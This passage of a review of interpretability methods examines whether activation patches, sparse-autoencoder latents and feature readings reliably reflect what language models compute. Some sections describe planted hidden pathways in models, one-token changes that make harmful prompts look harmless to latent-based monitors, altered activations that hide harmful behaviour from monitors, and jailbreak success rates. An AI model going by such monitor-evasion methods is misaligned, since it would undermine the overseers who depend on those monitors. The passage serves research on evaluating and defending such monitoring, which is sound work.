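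An unnatural activation is harmless for most purposes if its differences from a natural one don't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it switches on units that would otherwise be inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units, whose sum is positive for class A and zero for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B activations raises the sum to 0.5, so the network classifies it as A, as intended. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is zero for every natural activation of either class.

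The same patch can also have an effect that a test misses. In an extended version of the network, a second input provides context, and a large enough context value makes the network answer C. At a context value of 0.9, the network answers C only when patched. A researcher who tested only smaller values would think the patch just changed B to A.

One remedy is to move the altered activation to the nearest average of natural class-A activations. In this example, that turns the third unit off and the network no longer answers A. Grant and colleagues conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural state. But an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. The nearest average here is the midpoint between the two class-A activations, where the sum is zero, so the network wouldn't answer A there anyway.

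Grant and colleagues' main remedy is to add a penalty to the search for a direction. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the intended values, and penalise the search if the patched activation is far from this average. In a replication of an experiment on a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, a search with a version of the penalty also found directions that worked better on groups of classes left out of the search. The penalty discourages all unnatural activations, because they had no general way to distinguish harmless ones from harmful ones.

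Distance from natural activations is a poor way to distinguish patches that succeed through a model's usual mechanism from those that succeed through a different one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to seven billion parameters. Each pathway switched on only when an activation went further in some direction than it did on any of the test prompts, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. For each successful patch, they could then turn the pathways off and check whether the patch still worked.

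One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Distance to the nearest natural activation was not a good warning sign of a hidden pathway. In every model, patches that succeeded through one were closer to a natural activation than genuine successes more often than not. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations was often enough to trigger a hidden pathway, whereas genuine successes needed larger changes.

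In their own test, they hold each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. The test worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

Searching for a direction made the problem worse. In models with easily detectable hidden pathways, between 81% and 100% of the search's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mostly on those pathways. This shows that a search will use a shortcut that is easier than the model's own mechanism, but it does not show that ordinary models contain such shortcuts. In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all successes to under 5%, and the patches still succeeded 87% to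 89% of the time.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended on neurons outside their natural range. But with a less standard search, which excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal, 49 of 154 successes on a subject-verb agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to depend on such neurons. The low rate with standard methods is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push individual neurons outside their range. In the models with added pathways, the same criterion detected at least 80% of the wrong successes when individual neurons left their range, but under 3% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

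### Comparing a replacement model with the original

Researchers also use interventions to test explanations built from many latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

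To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement more exact by adding back the transcoder's errors and freezing the attention patterns and the rescaling at their values from the original run. This "local replacement model" gives the same output as the original on that prompt by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two compute the output in the same way. They compare the local model to an approximation of a curve that is exact at one point and gets worse further away.

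They therefore test mechanistic faithfulness, their term for how well the two models' responses to perturbations match. They usually intervene in the original model by setting a group of latents to the negative of its original strength, then check whether other latents and the output change as the replacement model's graph predicts. This is close to Hu and colleagues' recommendation to work out in advance which later quantities should change and which should not.

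For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When researchers flipped the latents for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path changed and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. When they flipped the latents for a number ending in 9, adding 6 and 6 in the same way would have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which path would change, but not which wrong answer would result.

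Ameisen and colleagues report that the results across prompts generally agree qualitatively with their graphs, with some deviations. But they kept the attention patterns fixed during the perturbations too, so the results don't show how changing a latent would have altered what the model attends to. Latents also never have negative strengths in ordinary runs, so flipping their sign creates another state that the network doesn't reach by itself.

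The earlier experiment that swapped the completions of two lines of Python code was narrower but stricter. The decomposition had to predict exactly which wrong answers the edited model would give, and the model ran without frozen attention.

### Whether many routes rule out causal explanation

Some researchers think these problems point to a limit on causal explanation itself. They argue that if a network can produce the same behaviour in many ways internally, breaking it into causal parts won't let us reliably predict or control what it does. They cite self-repair and experiments in which people deliberately altered a model's activations so that monitors stopped detecting harmful behaviour, even though it continued.

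Self-repair gives this argument less support than it may seem to. The 70% figure comes from the layers where the response was strongest, and part of that response was reduced cancellation, not a second route to the answer. Interventions can reveal a second route where one exists. In one of McGrath and colleagues' examples, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. "Layer 18 supports the answer, and layer 20 contributes more if layer 18 is missing" is still a causal explanation, although a longer one. The practical difficulty is that explaining a large model may take a great many such clauses.

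The same evidence could support a higher-level explanation. If either of two layers can retrieve the fact that Honus Wagner played baseball, "the model retrieved the sport" is true whichever layer did it, but an explanation that names one layer is false when the other did it. This is the usual argument from multiple realizability. But the repair was incomplete, so the higher-level explanation may predict the correct answer but not the drop in the model's confidence.

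The deliberately altered activations are harder to explain at a higher level, because the monitors' readings changed while the behaviour stayed the same. An explanation that relies on those readings therefore fails, even if it is about features rather than particular layers. A higher-level explanation would have to cite something else that the altered and unaltered activations share. If they share only the fact that they lead to the harmful behaviour, the explanation is as empty as the one in Molière that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The fact that different activations produce the same behaviour therefore supports a higher-level explanation only if researchers can identify a shared internal state and show that changing it changes the behaviour.

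## Whether feature readings survive small changes to the input

Someone who can alter a model's activations directly can change a monitor's readings while the model behaves as before. Most people can only change the prompt, so it matters more in practice whether a small change to the input can do the same.

If a small change to the input alters both the feature readings and the output, the explanation may still be right, as it was for the earlier network that computes A − B. Researchers need to measure the output too if they want to distinguish this case from one where only the readings change.

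### Heat maps and synthetic images

The problem first came up with explanations that don't use internal features. An attribution map colours each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the classification. In 2017 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The predicted class stayed the same, but the maps highlighted different parts of the picture. Many such maps measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input, and that response can differ sharply between two nearly identical images even when the predicted class is the same.

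Another method, feature visualisation, searches for a synthetic image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues added circuitry to image classifiers so that the visualisations showed unrelated pictures the researchers had chosen, while the classifiers' outputs on ordinary photographs changed little. A visualisation depends on how a network responds to images unlike any photograph, so it can be a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs.

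### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same problem for autoencoder latents. Their adversary can change or add only one token, for example to make a harmful prompt look harmless to a monitor that reads latents. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They paired texts with unrelated meanings, such as a harmful and a harmless request, or a business and a sports headline. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the latents at the end.

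They measured how similar two readings $z$ and $z'$ were by

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k},$$

where $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active latents. Each pair of texts started with an overlap below 30%, or 35% for the smallest model. The main results were as follows.

| Aim of the one-token change | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the reading unlike the original | Overlap with the original fell to about 20–30% |
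| Make the reading like the unrelated text's | Overlap with the unrelated text nearly doubled |
| Turn off a chosen latent | Worked for about 90% of latents |
| Turn on a latent that the unrelated text activates | Worked for over 60% of latents |
| Turn on one of the least active latents | Consistently failed, probably because many were dead |

These figures are averages over every position where the token could go. An adversary who picked the best position would do better.

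To check whether the attacks had changed the model's representation of the text, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one property from an activation, such as whether a headline is about business. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed the autoencoder's reading without substantially altering the model's representation.

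This is probably right for the broad topic, but each probe tested only one property, while the overlap counts every active latent. Replacing one word in a headline of five to ten tokens can change its meaning a lot even if it remains a business headline, so some latents should change too. The researchers also did not systematically measure whether the models' outputs stayed the same. They read some of the models' own summaries of the texts and found that these sometimes differed but rarely reflected the new token. The study therefore shows that a monitor based on these latents is easy to mislead, but it is weaker evidence that the latents misdescribe the model.

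When Li and colleagues made a harmless change, having a language model replace one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original set of active latents also fell, to between 66% and 73%. But none of the individual latents they tracked, including the most active ones, switched on or off. An explanation that cites only a few strong latents may therefore survive a synonym even when the full list of active latents changes.

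### Latents near the cut-off

Weak latents are less stable partly because their scores are close to the autoencoder's cutoff between active and inactive. Suppose the autoencoder keeps the two highest-scoring latents, and the top three scores are 0.90, 0.52 and 0.51. If replacing a word with a synonym lowers the second score by 0.02, the third latent takes its place. The old and new sets of active latents then overlap by only 50%, although no score has changed by more than 0.02.

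In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 that keep only the $k$ highest scores. Latents active on at least half of all inputs nearly always stayed active. Among latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, 65% stayed active when $k$ was 32, but only 50% when $k$ was 128. The total number of latents made little difference.

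A larger $k$ also gave more accurate reconstructions, so choosing an autoencoder for its low reconstruction error can make the readings less stable. Distance from the cut-off was a good predictor of which active latents would drop out under paraphrase. Of those closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away.

Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty to keep a text's active latents ranked above competing latents on its paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the share of rare latents in GPT-2 that survived paraphrasing from 47% to 56%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The penalty made little difference for Qwen 2.5, where at least 93% already survived, and none for Gemma 2, where about 65% survived.

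These percentages may not apply to ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole text before reading the latents, whereas people usually read latents at single tokens. Some of the losses may also be correct, since a latent for a particular word should turn off when the paraphrase drops that word.

Latents can also fail to activate on clear examples of what they seem to represent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected snippets that activated a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. Of 1,347 Gemma 2 2B latents that automated tests had rated as easy to interpret, 82 activated on half of the new snippets or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor snippets do not explain these failures, because people judged 79% of the new snippets that did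 not activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did.

One known cause is absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mathematics stays off because a narrower latent for algebra is on. An explanation based on the active latents would then leave out mathematics, even if the model represents it as usual. The true share of unreliable latents could be higher than these figures, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that latents in wider autoencoders were less reliable on average. Huang and colleagues saw almost no effect of width in GPT-2 once they held $k$ fixed. In Gemma 2, the survival rate of rare latents under paraphrase fell from 67% to 65% when they quadrupled the autoencoder's width at the same $k$.

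A useful feature reading should change when the relevant attribute of the input changes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents from two vision models to human-labelled concepts, then tested the matches with targeted changes to single attributes. Larger autoencoders sometimes did worse on this test.

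### How small interferences add up

When a tiny change flips the output as well as the readings, the network itself may be at fault. Superposition could explain why networks are so easy to mislead in this way. If an input change raises each feature $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, then interference changes the reading of a target feature $t$ by

$$\sum_{i \neq t} \delta_i\,(w_i \cdot w_t).$$

Suppose 10,000 features each overlap with the target by 0.015, some positively and some negatively. This was the typical interference for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. If an adversary changes each feature by 0.01, choosing the signs so that every contribution is positive, each change adds only 0.00015 to the target's reading. Together they add 1.5, which is more than the target's reading when it is fully on. With random signs, the same changes would typically add up to about 0.015, which a small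 negative offset would remove.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the errors can grow from layer to layer, because each false reading can interfere with further features. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that their toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial changes as the number of features per dimension rose, but they hesitated to extend this to real networks.

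Gorton and Lewis tested the link between the number of features a model stores and its vulnerability to adversarial changes in both directions, using toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When features were rarer, the models stored more of them and adversarial changes did more damage, except that vulnerability dipped when features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which uses adversarially altered inputs as well as ordinary ones, made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension.

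They had no direct measure of superposition in a real network, the image classifier ResNet18. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more latents than clean ones, and in the last stage of the network a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351. Both results fit their theory, but the evidence is indirect. An adversarial change could switch on many latents simply by producing an unusual activation, even if interference was not the cause.

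Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025) tested the more specific prediction that the overlaps between directions determine what a successful adversarial change looks like. They trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the evidence into a third as many dimensions as there were classes. The changes that fooled these networks closely matched the ones calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts to fool them succeeded.

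The overlaps also explained why an adversarial input made for one network often fools another. Such inputs fooled the second network 98% of the time when the training data forced both networks to arrange their classes in the same way, but only 5% of the time when the data allowed different arrangements.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained larger image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the final one. In one case, altering an image of a truck so that the network called it a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the narrow layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16.

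But some adversarial changes succeeded even with ten dimensions. Overlap between the class directions explains little about why these succeeded, although features in earlier layers might interfere with each other. Stevinson and colleagues therefore say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that they haven't shown it is necessary.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2019. They argued that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that correlate with the class, and that networks use these patterns because they improve accuracy. Small changes to an image can easily reverse them. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, for example by labeling a dog as a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. The new network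 did well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are also found in images of real cats.

Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition can explain this result too. An alteration that exploits interference would activate combinations of circuits that are useful on ordinary images, so a new network could learn something real from it.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the altered dog image really has a property typical of cats, and the network has detected it. If interference is the cause, the network registers a property that the image lacks. In both cases, "the network output 'cat' because its cat feature was on" may be a correct explanation. It is wrong only if we take the feature reading as a description of the image.

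Both views could be partly right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) gave a toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for the fragile patterns. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to store and reduced superposition. However, the set-up nearly guarantees this result, because the allowed changes were, by a rough calculation, more than four times the highest value a weak feature could take, so an adversary could erase any of them. The experiment shows how the two views could fit together, but not that they do in real networks.

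There is also evidence that robustness doesn't always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer effectively uses. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation across many inputs, the estimate is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

$F$ is 4 when four latents share the activation equally, and about 1.2 when one latent has 97% of it and the others have 1% each.

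When networks had to distinguish only two classes, adversarial training increased $F$, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced $F$, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

Bereska and colleagues take this to contradict the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. It contradicts the simple prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but $F$ counts features without measuring how harmfully they overlap, so a network could store more features in a safer arrangement. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarially trained toy models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Their ResNet18 result may also be compatible with the new one,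 because those classifiers had to distinguish a thousand classes, and Bereska and colleagues saw features disappear on harder tasks. Shi and colleagues judge that the formula for adding up interference doesn't by itself establish that superposition is the source of vulnerability.

### Putting an autoencoder inside the model

Inserting an autoencoder can make a model harder to mislead, even though one-token changes can easily alter the autoencoder's readings. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the model ran, then measured how often adversarial text added to a harmful request got the model to comply. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for one kind of adversarial text and from 19% to 10%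 for another, even though the text had been tailored to the modified models.

Adversarial text also transferred less well from one model to another when all the models had autoencoders. The median success rates for the two kinds of text were 2.65% and 5.35%, compared with 8.75% and 15.25% between unmodified models.

Sparser autoencoders gave more protection. Text made for the unmodified Gemma 2 9B worked on that model 77% of the time, compared with 21% with an autoencoder that used about 310 active latents and 0.9% with one that used about 11. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend, with rates between 0.5% and 2.3%. But in a separate test on 50 prompts, text made for the unmodified Llama worked 34% of the time, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

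This could mean that the latents capture stable features and filter out everything else. It could also mean that the reconstruction loses information, including the fine detail that the adversarial text relied on. Information loss explains the trend with sparsity more directly, because an autoencoder with fewer active latents generally discards more of the activation. Saiyed and colleagues describe the autoencoder as a bottleneck.

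The side effects also suggest that the autoencoders lose information. An autoencoder at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B gave the strongest protection, but with it in place the model complied with 12% of harmful requests that had no adversarial text. The autoencoder at layer 35 gave much less protection, and 51% of the transferred adversarial text still worked.

Results on much simpler classifiers show that sparsity can improve robustness without any claim about a network's features. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, studied classifiers that first compress an image linearly. If the score is $a \cdot x + b$ and every pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the classification is guaranteed to stay the same as long as

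$$\varepsilon < \frac{|a \cdot x + b|}{\sum_j |a_j|}.$$

Suppose the score is 1. If the classifier has 100 weights of 0.1, they sum to 10, so changes of up to 0.1 per pixel are safe. If it has a single weight of 1, changes of up to 1 are safe, even though both weight vectors have the same Euclidean length. The classifier that depends on many pixels is easier to fool because many small changes can add up, as they do with interference. This guarantee doesn't carry over to autoencoders, because sparsity there means that few latents are active at a time, not that each component depends on few pixels.

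One way to separate the two readings would be to replace the activation with an equally inaccurate substitute that has no interpretable latents. If that protected the model just as well, the features would not explain the protection. Saiyed and colleagues examined which latents the adversarial texts activated. Texts made for different models shared about 36% of their most active latents, compared with 9% for random text. The latents therefore reflect something the adversarial texts have in common, which may help people detect such texts. But this overlap doesn't show that the readings are stable, since the researchers didn't test whether the latents for the original request stayed the same after the adversarial text was added.

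## Whether the features survive a new training run or a new decomposition

An explanation that cites a latent depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. If a second autoencoder trained on the same activations has no such latent, the latent may be an artifact of the method rather than a feature of the network.

### Two autoencoders from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. Each had about 32,000 latents and was trained on the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights (the "seed") differed. Because the latents come out in an arbitrary order, Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder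 directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

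Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training on GPT-2 was robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose mention previous estimates of over 90% overlap. Those autoencoders were smaller and used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty, whereas most newer ones keep only the $k$ largest strengths (TopK). Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with a sparsity penalty. With TopK, the overlap fell as they added latents or raised $k$, and rose with longer training.

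The unshared latents were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting when it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and their directions had a similarity of only 0.10. So a feature missing from one autoencoder may appear in another trained with a different seed.

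### Changing the number of latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough autoencoder would find a complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one.

If adding a latent to the smaller autoencoder lowers its reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the autoencoder lacked. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest autoencoder had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text that activated this latent, the smallest autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match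 in the smallest autoencoder.

Other latents raised the error when added, because the smaller autoencoder already had similar ones. Some of the added latents resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents, like the composed latent "red square" in the earlier example. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

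These parts explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the latents weren't simply sums of them. Splitting a latent also doesn't show which description the network uses. In the earlier example of a layer that stores animals, one circuit read "size" and another read "bear", so both were features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a unique and complete list of features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. An explanation based on latents should therefore state which autoencoder it used and give further evidence that the network works at that level of detail.

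### Two bases for the same plane

A latent that fails to reappear may have been replaced by others that describe the same part of the activation. Take the earlier features A, B and C, at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. Suppose one training run finds these three directions, and another finds D, E and F, which are the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees:

$$w_D = (0.5,\; 0.87), \qquad w_E = (-1,\; 0), \qquad w_F = (0.5,\; -0.87).$$

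Any activation in the plane can be written as a sum of at most two directions from either set, with nonnegative strengths. The activation $(1, 0)$ is A at strength 1, or the sum of D and F at strength 1 each. The activation $(0.5, 0.87)$ is D at strength 1, or the sum of A and B at strength 1 each. Each direction's closest match in the other set has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 no features count as shared between the two runs, even though both sets describe the same plane.

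Whether the seed matters here depends on the data and the training objective. If only one of A, B and C is on at a time, a sparsity penalty favours the first set, because it needs a total strength of 1 and the second needs 2. The first set loses this advantage if the autoencoder may always use two latents. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set is better, and the starting weights can determine which one the autoencoder learns.

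*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a related point about linear autoencoders, which have no ReLU or cut-off. All their best solutions project the data onto the same subspace, and the training procedure determines the basis within it. A sparse autoencoder has less freedom, since only reordering and rescaling its latents leaves the result exactly the same. But other changes to latents that are often active together can leave the result nearly the same.

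### Unstable latents in a stable region

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

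Stable latents more often responded to phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" and similar expressions, while unstable ones more often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor". Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction hurt the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Rarity doesn't explain this, because unstable latents were active nearly half as often as stable ones and four times as many were removed.

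Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but their directions were concentrated in a region that reappeared across autoencoders. The main directions of that region in one autoencoder also accounted well for the unstable latents in the others. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in artificial data with 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the autoencoders recovered much the same plane.

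In GPT-2, however, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, unstable latents take up 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions (about 450 to 500), compared with about 80% for stable latents. The region may contain many small planes like the one in the artificial data, but the researchers haven't isolated them, and they don't think they have shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

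Using subspaces instead of latents also makes an explanation less specific. The claim "the output depends on the position in this plane" is true whichever basis a run finds. But it is true both of a network that computes A − B and of one that computes A, so we can't use it to predict what happens when B increases.

Stability can also come from the method. With about the same number of active latents, autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Principal components are an extreme case, because anyone who computes them from the same activations gets the same directions, yet in the earlier tests on Gemma 2 9B there was no sign that they were special to the network. A latent that reappears across runs is therefore not an accident of the seed, but it could still come from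 a bias that every run shares.

### Autoencoders on networks that never learned anything

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for one such bias by training autoencoders on networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some had their initial, untrained weights, and others had trained weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token, so the same word never produced the same input twice.

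They scored the latents automatically. A language model described what activated a latent and then, in a separate prompt, used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated it. In many settings, especially in the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. With the noise control, the scores were close to chance.

The scores measure whether a latent responds consistently to text that a person or a language model can describe. A random network can meet this standard because it still gives each word its own vector and passes a scrambled version of that vector through the layers. A latent for the word "firm" would correctly describe those activations, but it couldn't explain any skill at predicting text, because the network has none.

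Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while those in random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. The scores did not reflect this difference. The researchers claim that a high average score isn't evidence of learned features, not that autoencoders fail to find such features in trained networks.

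Later work found several measurements that do separate the two cases:

- When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores.
- Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders for SmolLM2-135M and for a random copy of it. A measure of how the latents' directions are arranged stayed within 1% of its theoretical minimum for the random copy, and was higher for the trained model in all ten layers they compared.
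- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three models without an autoencoder. Its search for 175 chosen features found none in random versions of two models and 11 in the third. An open-ended search found one candidate in 600 attempts, which responded to unrelated words.

These results show that training leaves a structure that random weights lack, but none of them shows that the network uses a particular latent. The 2025 result therefore revealed a problem with the scores and didn't prove that the latents are all artefacts. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) found that standard measures of autoencoder quality also fail to separate a trained particle-physics model from an untrained one. It therefore tests each latent for a causal effect and for reappearance across seeds, and compares the results with autoencoders trained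 on an untrained model and on shuffled activations.

### Different networks that learn to add

If two autoencoders give different descriptions of the same network, at least one description is incomplete or misleading. Different descriptions of two separately trained networks may both be right, because training can produce different mechanisms for the same task.

Modular addition is the best-studied example. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs the remainder of $a + b$ after division by $n$. With $n = 12$ this is clock arithmetic, so 8 + 9 gives 5. Trained networks often place the numbers around a circle, and researchers had described two circuits that use it: a "clock" circuit, which adds the angles of $a$ and $b$, and a "pizza" circuit, which averages the two points. These looked like different algorithms, and a single network could contain both.

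McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that they are two versions of one algorithm and compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders together can identify a number. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each neuron in the networks' first layer responds to $a$ and $b$ roughly as a sine wave with some frequency $f$, meaning that the wave repeats $f$ times between 0 and $n$. The neuron is active only for a group of numbers that are close together when reordered by that frequency. It therefore only narrows down the answer, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it down differently.

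If the network uses $m$ frequencies, the score of a possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$s(c) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(c - a - b)}{n}\right).$$

Every cosine is 1 at the correct answer, and at other answers the cosines partly cancel. With $n = 7$ and only the frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so the lead is narrow. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the correct answer scores 3 and all the others score −0.5. McCracken and colleagues prove that a network doesn't need every frequency when $n$ is large. If the frequencies are random, the number needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

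McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, over many training settings. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves often left the accuracy at 100%, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. Later layers of the transformers needed more complicated waves. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the input numbers were an exception and used every available frequency, about $n/2$. Adding a layer or a trainable representation sharply reduced the number, and they don't know why.

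Something similar seems to happen in language models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) is one of the studies behind the earlier point that an algorithm can persist even when different components come to carry it out. Hu and colleagues treat the stable subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found as a similar case. When one level of description is more stable than another, Hu and colleagues accept that the answer may be to keep the original level, move to a more abstract one, or use several for different parts of a mechanism.

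### Whether the right level is the one that recurs

Recurrence across networks is a good reason to prefer an explanation when the question is about networks in general. An explanation of modular addition that names particular neurons will be false of the next network trained on the task, while one in terms of frequencies will probably still be true. Recurrence is a weaker reason when the question is about a single network, because its wrong answer to a particular sum may well come from an oddity in its weights that no other network shares.

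The more serious objection is that a description can recur because it is vague. "The network computes the remainder of $a + b$" is true of every network that has learned the task, but it only restates what we wanted to explain. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their description allows different implementations, and those differences can matter. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle, their average is close to the centre, so a pizza circuit, unlike a clock circuit, loses most of its information about their sum at that frequency. The shared description covers both circuits partly because it omits this difference.

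Something specific can also recur without explaining much, like the French-detecting neurons described earlier, which hardly mattered in the largest model.

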